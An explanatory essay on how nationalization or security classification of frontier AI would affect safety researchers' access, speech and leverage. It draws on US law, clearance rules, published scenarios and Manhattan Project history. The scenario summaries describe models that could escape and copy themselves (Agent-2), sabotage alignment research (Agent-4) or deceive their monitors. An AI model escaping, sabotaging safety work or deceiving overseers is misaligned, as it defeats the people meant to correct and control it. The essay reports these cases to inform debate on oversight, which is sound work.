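# How nationalization or security classification of frontier AI would affect safety researchers inside and outside the project

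## What government control and secrecy rules would change for a safety researcher

Nationalization of frontier AI would mean that a state takes ownership of a company building the most capable AI systems, or takes direct command of its work. Security classification would legally restrict certain information to people the government has authorized to see it. A government could do either without the other. Both would affect researchers who study whether these systems are safe, because their job is largely to examine the systems and tell others what they find. Some of these researchers work inside the leading companies, while others work at universities, non-profits and institutes that have no role in the projects they worry about.

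As of early December 2026, the US government had not taken over any AI laboratory, so the evidence is limited to existing laws, past secret projects in nuclear weapons and cryptography, and a few recent cases in which the government intervened directly in AI companies. These can show which pressures to expect, but they are a poor guide to how strong those pressures would be.

### The starting point: a private laboratory

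A safety researcher at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI can typically query models before their public release, examine their internal workings and run experiments on the company's computers. An outside researcher gets the released product and any further access the company grants. In exchange for her greater access, the insider has to keep information confidential. Her employer owns the research, and managers can hold a paper back because it would help a competitor or an attacker.

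Researchers can share opinions more freely than findings. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) recounts an exchange in which neither person needed an official's permission to post. Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, responded by publicly putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

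A researcher can also decline a task and risk dismissal, or resign and join a rival. Departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to disparage the company, which dropped the demand after the terms became public in 2024. Since January 2026 a California statute, SB 53, has barred large developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company. Researchers at private companies therefore already face secrecy and pressure, but the sanctions are mostly civil, and a worried employee has options outside the company.

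### Degrees of government control

Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government customers, export controls and national-security vetoes rather than a seizure. He thinks it has already begun by this definition, which is a generous one. These steps affect researchers very differently, and some change nothing for them.

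A government equity stake in an AI company need not affect a safety researcher's work. The government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and by late 2026 it held shares in 41 companies, according to an analysis that CBS News cites in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Kalash wants any stake in an AI company to be passive. A ring-fenced public fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended and no power over what models may output. Under that design, the purchase would not change a researcher's access or publication rules. Outside researchers might even benefit, because Kalash would have the state ask for research access and safety testing in return for public computing power or contracts. But a stake can also carry a veto. The "golden share" that the government obtained in U.S. Steel in 2025 lets the president block moves such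 as shifting production abroad, and a similar share in an AI laboratory could carry a veto over releasing a model or a paper.

Contracts can restrict speech more directly. A standard clause in US defense contracts forbids the company from releasing even unclassified information about the contracted work without an official's written approval, unless the information is already public or the official has agreed in writing that it is fundamental research. A researcher who tests a model adapted for the military may therefore need the Pentagon's approval to publish a result she could have published freely about the commercial version. Her access does not change unless the contract involves classified material.

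The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company put government orders ahead of its other business, and lets agencies demand information from it. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, a requirement that President Trump cancelled in January 2025. Such a requirement gives officials a researcher's results but doesn't stop her from talking about them. A priority order is more intrusive because it could determine which model the company works on next and how fast. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the act in 2026. It is doubtful that the act allows the government to seize a company outright. Ackerman calls it the tool for confiscating the AI companies, but the part that let the government requisition property lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's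 steel mills without authority from Congress.

Export controls divide colleagues by immigration status. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export", and the company may need a license first. The rules do not cover published information, so they restrict who can take part in the work more than what the laboratory can publish. Universities rely heavily on an exemption for "fundamental research", but it covers only work that researchers are free to publish. Much of a company safety team's work is proprietary and does not qualify. A federal order in June 2026 already imposed one nationality restriction by barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's models.

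Classifying some of a laboratory's work would divide its staff by security clearance, the government's finding that a person may receive classified information. Those with a clearance could continue the classified work. They would sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government, and many would have to submit their later writing for prepublication review. Colleagues without a clearance would lose access to that work, even if it concerned a model they had trained. A similar division may have begun on a small scale. The executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 provides for classified benchmarks for AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a machine-written summary that no editor had yet reviewed. If the summary is right, some of a company's researchers may never see the questions officials used to grade their model.

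A full takeover would make the researcher an employee of the federal government or of a contractor running a federal facility. The government would own the models, the logs and her notes. A takeover would also make it much more dangerous for her and her colleagues to organize a walkout. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Sam Altman was back as chief executive within days. Government employees could still resign individually, but federal law forbids them to strike.

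### What the government may classify

Most US secrets are classified under *Executive Order 13526*, which the Obama administration issued in 2009. The order still set the rules in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system. To classify something for the first time, an official must have the authority to do so and be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The level depends on that damage: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence activities, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.

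The condition that matters most for AI is that the US government must own the information, have produced it or had it produced, or control it. Control here means that an agency has authority to regulate access to the information. A discovery that a private laboratory makes with its own staff, money and machines meets none of these criteria, so officials cannot classify it under the order, even if they find it alarming.

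A government contract can make a laboratory's work subject to classification. If a government contractor, licensee or grantee produces something that it believes requires classification, it must protect the material and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. A takeover would make all of the laboratory's work subject to classification, since the government would then own it. The limits on which categories of information can be classified would do little to protect safety research, because one category covers the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and projects relating to national security, which is a fair description of what safety researchers look for. A finding that a particular model can deceive its monitors, or can break into a power grid, would fit that category better than most of the laboratory's other output.

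The order does limit what officials may classify. They may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. A general method for reading a neural network's internal states might qualify as basic research, but the same method applied to a model in military use probably would not, and the government decides which research qualifies. Officials also may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. People with authorized access who think a classification is improper may challenge it, and the Obama administration required agencies to protect them from retribution and to offer review by an impartial official or panel. They can then appeal to a panel of senior officials from several departments. A researcher inside a state project could use this process, but people without access could not, and it is meant to settle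 what stays secret, not whether the system is dangerous.

Nuclear information, by contrast, can be secret without any official deciding to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its successor of 1954 define "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has removed from the category. The definition doesn't require the government to own or produce the information. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On the government's reading, a physicist working alone with library books could create Restricted Data.

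The main test of that reading came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the 1954 act, and in March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it could be corrected later. The magazine's lawyers accepted clearances to read the secret filings. Morland and his editors refused them because the accompanying agreements would have barred them from discussing what they meant to publish. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same material, the government dropped its case, and the article ran in November. No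 appeals court ever ruled on whether the government may suppress information that a private person has worked out independently.

The Atomic Energy Act already applies to some work at AI laboratories. A researcher who tests whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may find Restricted Data in its answers, even without a government contract. The act does not apply outside the nuclear field. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it is unclear whether the courts would uphold it, because the *Progressive* case ended without a final ruling.

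The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 does cover purely private work in any field, through the patent office. When a defense agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the commissioner of patents must order the applicant to keep it secret and must withhold the patent. The order lasts a year, the government can renew it, and breaking it is a crime. The Act's use against safety research is limited because it takes effect through a patent application, and someone who finds a flaw in a model's training writes a paper or a memo about it and seldom files for a patent. None of these laws covers an ordinary finding of that kind, made with private money and with no nuclear content, until the government buys the work, takes over the laboratory or persuades Congress to legislate.

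### How a researcher would get a clearance

A person can apply for a security clearance only if an employer sponsors them for a job that requires one, and a private employer must itself be cleared. The National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains that a company cannot nominate itself for this "facility clearance". A government customer or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for a specific contract, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines its ownership, including any foreign ownership or influence. That review could be difficult for AI companies, several of which have taken money from Gulf sovereign funds. The sponsorship rule also leaves most outside safety researchers without a way to get a clearance, because a small non-profit with no government contract has nobody to sponsor it.

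The researcher fills in a long questionnaire about her life, and investigators check it. An adjudicator then weighs the file against the thirteen guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which took effect in 2017. The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, debts, drug use and criminal conduct, among other things, and the adjudicator must resolve doubts in favor of national security. Having parents in China, or having worked closely with colleagues there for years, can matter much more than her technical career, which counts for little.

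Getting a security clearance takes months. In 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) told an industry committee that a first Top Secret clearance in industry took an average of 243 days and a Secret one 197 days, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. In both cases, adjudication took longer than the investigation. At that pace, a researcher who applied on 1 January, the day their laboratory came under federal control, could expect Top Secret access around 1 September.

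The figures for the whole government look better, partly because officials have counted differently. In the second quarter of fiscal 2026, the fastest 90% of cases took 148 days for high-risk positions, the tier that includes Top Secret, and 85 days for moderate-risk ones, against targets of 75 and 40 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Leaving out the slowest tenth makes the process look faster, and the council has begun to report investigation times for all cases instead. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that average times for first Top Secret clearances lengthened between fiscal 2022 and 2025, but the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows improvement since then. The supplement adds that about 80% of people being vetted can start work before the final decision,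 though only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting work does not in itself give someone access to classified information, but agencies can also grant temporary access, and a government trying to keep a laboratory running after taking it over would presumably use every shortcut available.

A security clearance alone would not give a researcher access to everything in the project. The Obama administration's order on classified information also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the specific information. For especially sensitive work, officials can set up special access programs, which limit access to a small number of people. These rules suit a project whose parts can be studied separately. But a researcher trying to find out why a model misbehaves may have to trace the problem from the training data to the monitoring system, and someone else would decide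 whether she needed to know about each part.

### Citizens, permanent residents and everyone else

Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, reserves security clearances for US citizens. An agency can make an exception if it has compelling reasons to use a non-citizen's special expertise. That person can receive limited access for a specific project, at no higher level than the government would release to their own country, and only if investigators can examine the previous ten years of their life. For contractors' staff, the exception does not cover Top Secret information or Restricted Data.

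Export law draws its line elsewhere, treating permanent residents and protected refugees much as it treats citizens:

| Person at a US laboratory | Export-controlled technology | Classified information |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No license needed | Eligible after vetting, with need to know |
| Permanent resident | No license needed | No clearance; limited access in rare cases |
| Protected refugee or asylee | No license needed | No clearance; limited access in rare cases |
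| Foreign national on a work visa | License may be needed, depending on the technology and country | No clearance; limited access in rare cases |

The difference between export controls and classification matters because AI laboratories recruit from all over the world. A French researcher with a green card could keep working on frontier models under strict export controls, but she would have to stop if the government classified them, no matter how long she had lived in the country or how much of the safety work was hers. A laboratory that had already adjusted to export rules would therefore still lose people on the day classification began, possibly including the only ones who understood a given safeguard.

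### Where matters stood in late 2026

The American debate on public ownership of AI companies in 2026 was mostly about money. On 5 June, President Trump told reporters that the public could have "a partnership in this revolution", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. By then, senior officials had held preliminary talks with Sam Altman of OpenAI and other AI companies about firms voluntarily ceding shares, according to press reports that a Reuters columnist summarized that month. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* recalls that Altman's idea, reported in July, was a 5% stake in OpenAI, with other leading companies giving a similar share to a public fund. Asked in the autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that", as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and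 Anthropic*.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went much further. His bill of 18 June would use a one-time tax to take half the stock of the largest AI companies and place it in a sovereign wealth fund. The threshold is $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). A commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. The commission would be a powerful new body for safety researchers to persuade. The bill would not by itself make anything secret, because even a shareholder with half the votes does not own the company's research.

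Ackerman would take full ownership of the companies without compensating their owners, arguing that a handful of rich men should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer rejects all of these proposals in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks both "hard" ownership and "soft" stakes would replace competition with political decisions, and he prefers broad taxes and general regulation. The objection most relevant to safety is conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News that a government with shares is a referee with a stake in the teams. Kalash, who favors limited stakes, concedes that a state that owns part of an AI company may investigate it less aggressively. A researcher who took a warning to such a government would be warning a part owner that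 gains when the product ships.

None of this had led to a government takeover. The White House's official position in its June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was still that the government would work "collaboratively with the private sector".

### Three questions

Ownership, secrecy and vetting can be combined in many ways, so calling a project "nationalized" or "classified" is a poor guide to what happens to the people in it. It is more useful to ask the same questions about each case, starting with who kept access to the system after the government stepped in, how much of it they could see, and who lost access because of their citizenship, a slow background investigation or a need-to-know rule.

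Researchers who stay in the project can gain leverage but lose independence, or the reverse. Leverage is the ability to change a project's decisions through expertise, refusal, resignation or appeal to others. Independence is the ability to reach and state a judgement about safety without the project's owner controlling one's access, job or speech. For example, a cleared adviser may be able to influence the official who decides, but the same official may be able to end her career by revoking her clearance.

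The last question is how much researchers outside the project could still find out, and whether anyone inside would have to listen to them. Classifying a model would not stop a university from studying other models or publishing general methods that the secret project might use. But outsiders could not check claims about the classified model without access to it.

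## Published scenarios of a state-run AI project

No government has yet run a frontier AI project, so the most detailed accounts of how one would treat its safety staff are speculative forecasts and policy essays. Two of the most influential come from former OpenAI researchers and describe who would keep access and who would lose it. Their writers and critics disagree sharply about whether a single state-run project would be safer.

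### Aschenbrenner's secure site

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that April, published the best-known case for a government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to follow soon afterwards. He also expected the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, and to deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

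The core research team, a few hundred people, would move to a secure site. They would have to accept "extreme vetting", constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a room built for handling classified information) and "reduced freedom to leave". Aschenbrenner doesn't explain that last phrase, which could mean anything from a long notice period to a legal ban on quitting. It may matter most to safety researchers, since the ability to quit is one of the few ways they can apply pressure today.

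He thinks the restrictions are worth it partly for safety. A private laboratory that slows down to fix a problem loses ground to its rivals, and he expects at least some laboratories to neglect safety under that pressure. A merged project would have no American rival, and if it were well ahead of China, it could use part of its lead to study a worrying result before training the next model. Secrecy would protect that lead. If another state stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), American precautions would no longer matter, because that state could run the model without any precautions.

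Aschenbrenner also wants someone to have the authority to decide on delays. In his example, tests of a new system are ambiguous and the project considers putting off its next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He doubts that ordinary regulation could handle such a choice and isn't confident that a government project could either. He offers the example in support of a government project, but it also shows how a safety team could lose the argument if it had only ambiguous test results to set against intelligence about an enemy. In the chapter, he doesn't propose giving researchers a vote, a right of appeal or a way to reach Congress, although he suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

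Classification could make it much more dangerous for safety researchers to ask outside experts for advice. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says the company did so because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which it considered a leak, according to The New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. If the document had contained classified information, he could have gone to prison for sharing it.

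### The firings and the leak in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how such controls might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its competitors. The government increases its control over OpenBrain without buying it. This is soft nationalization, in which the state gains control through contracts, orders, vetting or security rules while the company stays private.

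In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that a new model, Agent-2, might be able to escape and copy itself if it had a reason to. The company doesn't release it. The only people who know everything it can do are the immediate team, OpenBrain's leadership and security staff, a few dozen officials, and the Chinese spies who infiltrated the company years earlier. China steals the model in February, and the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team.

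In May, some employees lose their jobs or are taken off the work because OpenBrain's contract with the Pentagon now requires everyone working on its models to have a security clearance within two months. Officials speed up the process, and most employees get theirs in time. Those excluded are some of the foreign staff, employees whose politics look suspicious, and "AI safety sympathizers". The scenario gives a reason only for excluding the safety sympathizers, which is fear that they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain still keeps an alignment team, which tries to make its models pursue the intended goals and later finds the most serious problem in the story.

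The two-month deadline looks optimistic, since the average first Top Secret clearance in industry took about four times as long in 2026. A real project on that schedule would have to grant temporary access or leave people out until they were cleared. The order in which officials processed applications would then affect who could keep studying the model.

In *AI 2027*, outsiders learn little about OpenBrain's models. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain interprets "deployment" as public release and does not share its internal models. In July, outside evaluators get a weaker model, Agent-3-mini, one week before the public does. That week, one evaluator retrains it to guide amateurs effectively in designing a biological weapon. By August, the government is wiretapping OpenBrain's employees.

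In September, tests suggest that Agent-4, a model better at AI research than any human, is sabotaging work on AI alignment. The alignment researchers circulate a memo asking OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 until they know more. Management is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and China is only two months behind. In October, somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team. The White House, which also fears OpenBrain's growing power, sets up a committee of company and government representatives to run the company. The worried researchers present their case to the committee, while other researchers and executives argue that a slowdown would give up the American lead.

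So the firings in May don't prevent a leak. The researchers' privileged position doesn't achieve much either. In September they have access to both the model and management but can't get a decision. The government hears them only after someone breaks the rules, and in a classified project that person would risk prison.

Kokotajlo's group has since revised its dates but not its account of the safety staff. In July 2025 it moved its median forecast for an AI that codes better than any human to about a year and a half later. In November it added a reminder that 2027 had been its most likely single year, not its median.

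### Control without a merger

The government might never need to merge the laboratories. Some of the most advanced AI work takes place inside companies such as Google, which are worth trillions of dollars and have built products around it. A full takeover would be slow and expensive and would probably be challenged in court. Officials could get much of what they wanted by appointing directors, requiring approval for large training runs or stationing inspectors in each laboratory, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

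These measures would affect safety staff in different ways. A resident inspector would give a worried researcher an official to talk to on site. If officials had to approve each large training run, they could use her findings in deciding. A joint committee like OpenBrain's might provide neither, depending on who sat on it. As long as several companies remained, she could still leave one for another.

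Events in 2026 fit this gradual picture better than they fit a merger, although Aschenbrenner's forecast has until 2028 to come true. Anthropic limited access to a model called Mythos to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that a company that restricts a model in this way has already conceded the main premise of state control, that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. The article treats the decision as a precedent for controlled access, not as proof that complete nationalization is near.

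Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, has also published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario in which several companies stay in the race. A company's AI causes deaths, and the White House puts more federal staff into oversight posts at every AGI company. Congress requires the companies to give the weights of their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for national-security testing. It also authorizes $1.5 billion for research into interpretability (methods for understanding a model's internal workings) and control (methods for keeping an untrustworthy model from doing harm). Safety researchers would be much better off here than at OpenBrain, because the Department of Energy could run the same models and would have a reason to hire them.

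### Would a single project slow down?

Aschenbrenner's safety argument works only if the merged project would use its lead to slow down. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, accepts that a merger would reduce racing between American companies. Pooling their computers might also widen the lead over China. But China could respond by pooling its own, and bureaucracy or a loss of competing ideas could slow the American project. If the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, officials would also find it hard to explain why the project should stop, however large its lead.

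Competition also helps safety research in some ways. Forethought points out that rival companies have reasons to examine each other's systems, to publish safety work that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A merger would remove these incentives, and teams within the project might still race each other. A researcher who wanted a more careful employer would have no other American frontier lab to join.

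Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, question whether the United States should race to build superintelligence at all. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that China would then have good reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it finished. The technology would also have to improve extremely fast to give such an advantage, which would leave little time for safety work, and a race would draw money and people away from that work. If the project succeeded anyway, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country.

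The paper concludes that the two powers face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The paper's table prints these last two values in reverse, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the other side did. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, the expected value of restraint is 10*p*, and that of racing is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

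Nobody can measure these payoffs for real governments, and seeing the race as less dangerous would raise the threshold. But the calculation explains why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect checks on a treaty could be enough. The possible checks they list include whistleblowers and outside auditors. A secret project that fired likely whistleblowers and kept auditors out would make its own government's promises harder to believe.

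Later work continues this argument. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project run jointly by several governments, though Forethought describes most of the series as unfinished work that it doesn't plan to continue. Such a project would have to give foreign researchers access to its secrets, which US clearance rules make very difficult.

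### Security and outside scrutiny

Better security is probably the strongest reason for a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, calls all the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. Gladstone wants stricter vetting of the people who work on these systems. After studying the question for a year, Gladstone also concedes that a national superintelligence project would be hard to set up and secure.

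Vetting would help safety if it kept a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. It is less clear whether one big project would protect its model better than several companies could. Forethought expects a single project to have more resources and government help, but also to attract earlier and more serious attacks. It thinks the government could require strong security at several companies instead. In *AI 2027*, one spy gets through the clearance process because he isn't Chinese and nobody suspects him. Katzke and Futerman write that intense surveillance may put off the best researchers. Some safety researchers went into the field because they fear an AI race, and they may be among the first to refuse to work under surveillance on a project that is part of one.

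In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo argues that secrecy is a large part of the danger. He predicts that only a few dozen people will be responsible for working out whether the newest systems are trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and White House officials will read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. He expects the White House to hesitate to bring in many outside experts, because any of them might leak. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that this small group wrongly believes is safe.

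He used to favor secrecy because he worried that openness would make rivals race harder and hoped that the more responsible developers would get to AGI first. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse so much power. He also expects China to discover what is kept from the American public, just as the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That last argument is less convincing for American competitors, who don't have China's spies and might learn a good deal from published results.

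Kokotajlo would keep the weights secret, but he wants companies to publish what their best internal models can do and why they believe the models are safe. Employees could criticize that reasoning in public without prior approval. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model a company uses internally.

Forethought also tentatively opposes a single project because it would concentrate power. With fewer independent experts to notice, a project's leaders could more easily give an AI system a hidden loyalty to themselves. A merger could be less dangerous if the project only trained the basic models and tested their safety, while private companies adapted them and sold access. Researchers at those companies could then study models close to the most advanced. Forethought thinks a good version of either a single project or several would be much better than a bad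 version of the other, and it hasn't seen a design for a single project that would reliably constrain its leaders.

### Would scarcity give insiders leverage?

The handful of safety researchers who stay on a secret project might have more influence over the government than they ever had over a chief executive. The officials in charge would know little about AI, few safety experts would have clearances, and replacing one would take months. But the researchers would have this influence only if officials believed them, needed them and feared losing them.

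Officials who can't judge a technical claim have to rely on someone else, who may not be on the safety team. The project's managers would probably brief them more often than the safety team would, and would have a strong incentive to sound confident. In *AI 2027*, the president wonders whether the AI systems are on his side, and OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively. If experts disagree in front of him, a president with no technical background can pick the answer he prefers. Kokotajlo suggests that a project might deliberately confide in the president early so that he sees any later whistleblower as a traitor.

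Researchers could also convince officials of the danger and still fail to stop the project. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. Even if the safety team had persuaded it of every technical point behind the 10%, its decision would change only if the risk of building rose above the risk of waiting. The estimate for China would come from the intelligence agencies, and the safety team might not have clearance to see their evidence.

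Being hard to replace gives employees leverage only if the project can't continue without them. Safety researchers may therefore have less leverage than engineers, because their departure may remove an objection to a training run instead of delaying it. Automation would reduce the leverage of both groups. In AI 2027, OpenBrain finds the loss of staff in May only "somewhat costly" because AI systems already do so much of the work, and Aschenbrenner expects AI to have replaced most laboratory employees by the time superintelligence arrives.

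Congress could give the experts power that didn't depend on their being scarce. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or block major decisions, especially on training new models or giving existing ones wider permissions. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing the risks would not be judging their own work. The board would help a worried researcher a great deal, because the project could not go on without its agreement. But if the project's owner could choose the board's members or revoke their clearances, the board might not stay independent for long.

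Resignation would be a much less effective protest. When Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in 2026, he could tell the public what he was afraid of. Someone leaving a classified project could say that she had resigned, and perhaps that she was worried, but she could not lawfully describe a secret test result that had alarmed her, so the public couldn't tell whether she had found a catastrophic flaw or fallen out with her manager. She would also lose her access, and her job might go to someone with fewer doubts. Threatening to resign might work better than resigning, but only on officials who expected to be worse off without her.

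The project could also sideline her without a fight by leaving her clearance in place, moving her to other work, and deciding that she no longer needed to know about the model she had criticized. Colleagues who saw this would have good reason to word their next report more carefully.

In *AI 2027*, insiders defeat the government once, when the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive and backs off after intense protests by employees. They succeed by acting together, at a company that is still private, to protect their boss's job. If they were federal employees, they could not strike to demand a safety test.

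Officials would therefore probably listen more to cleared experts than to outsiders, but cleared experts would have fewer ways to respond if officials ignored them. Only a legal right to block decisions would clearly change that.

### If a project cleared 30 researchers

If a state project cleared 30 technical AI safety researchers, in line with Kokotajlo's "few dozen", 3% of the field would have access to its model, assuming a field of 1,000 people. That total is a round number, because nobody keeps a census and any count depends on who qualifies. The share would be 6% if the field had 500 people and 1.5% if it had 2,000.

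These percentages overstate the loss, because most of the other 970 would never have examined that model. A more useful measure is the chance that someone catches a mistake. Suppose the system that monitors the model has a subtle flaw. Each cleared researcher has full access and a 10% chance of spotting it. If the model were public, 200 outside specialists would also look, each with limited access and a 2% chance. When *n* people search independently and each has probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

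| Who looks for the flaw | People | Chance for each | Chance that someone finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cleared group with full access | 6 | 10% | 47% |
| All cleared researchers with full access | 30 | 10% | 96% |
| Outside specialists with limited access | 200 | 2% | 98% |

With these invented probabilities, 30 cleared researchers with full access are almost as likely to find the flaw as 200 outsiders. But if need-to-know rules let only six of them see the monitoring system, the chance of finding it falls by half. A similar loss could occur without such rules if all 30 use the same tests and share the same assumptions, because they might then find no more than six independent researchers would.

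An outsider who finds a flaw can publish it, other researchers can repeat her test, and the company has to answer in public. One of the 30 would instead report it to the project, and nobody independent of the project could then check whether it had fixed the flaw or whether the report had reached anyone with the power to order a fix. The government could restore some of that checking by giving security clearances to a second team that worked for Congress or another agency.

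In this example, Kokotajlo's 10,000 outsiders would be more than 300 times the size of the cleared team and ten times the size of the whole field, so most would have to come from elsewhere in computer science. No government could let that many people experiment with a model and expect its abilities to stay secret, so his proposal would require the government not to classify those abilities.

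## Scientists inside the Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

Proposals for a state-run AI project often take as their model the Manhattan Project, the US Army program that built the first atomic bombs. Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of it in September 1942, and at its peak it employed about 125,000 people. Scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico, plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium, and researchers at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago worked out how to make plutonium. Officials generally took these scientists seriously when they warned of a possible accident. The scientists had far less success when they advised the government not to bomb a Japanese city without warning.

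### What Groves allowed people to know

Groves insisted on compartmentalization, which meant that each person learned only what the job required. Most plant operators at Oak Ridge turned dials without knowing that they were separating uranium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to make an exception there because designing a bomb raised problems that involved every group in the laboratory. Scientists at Los Alamos could discuss the whole weapon at a weekly colloquium.

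The rule worked less well than officials claimed. After the Nagasaki bombing, Oak Ridge's newspaper told residents that only a few top scientists, engineers and officers had known what was going on. Howard Gest, then a young chemist at Oak Ridge, calls this a "ridiculous mythology" in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. He and dozens of colleagues had known enough to sign a petition about the bomb that July. Restrictions could even reveal secrets. When the Army suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, the physicist Leo Szilard correctly guessed that a test was near.

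Groves was much more flexible about whom he admitted than today's clearance rules allow. Enrico Fermi was still a citizen of Italy, an enemy country, when he started the world's first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942. Hans Bethe had left Germany after the Nazis dismissed him, and Edward Teller and Szilard came from Hungary. The project needed their knowledge, and they had personal reasons to want Hitler beaten. Oppenheimer was born in New York, but his wife and brother had been Communists, and security officers wanted to keep him out. In July 1943 Groves ordered them to clear him anyway, because he was "absolutely essential to the project".

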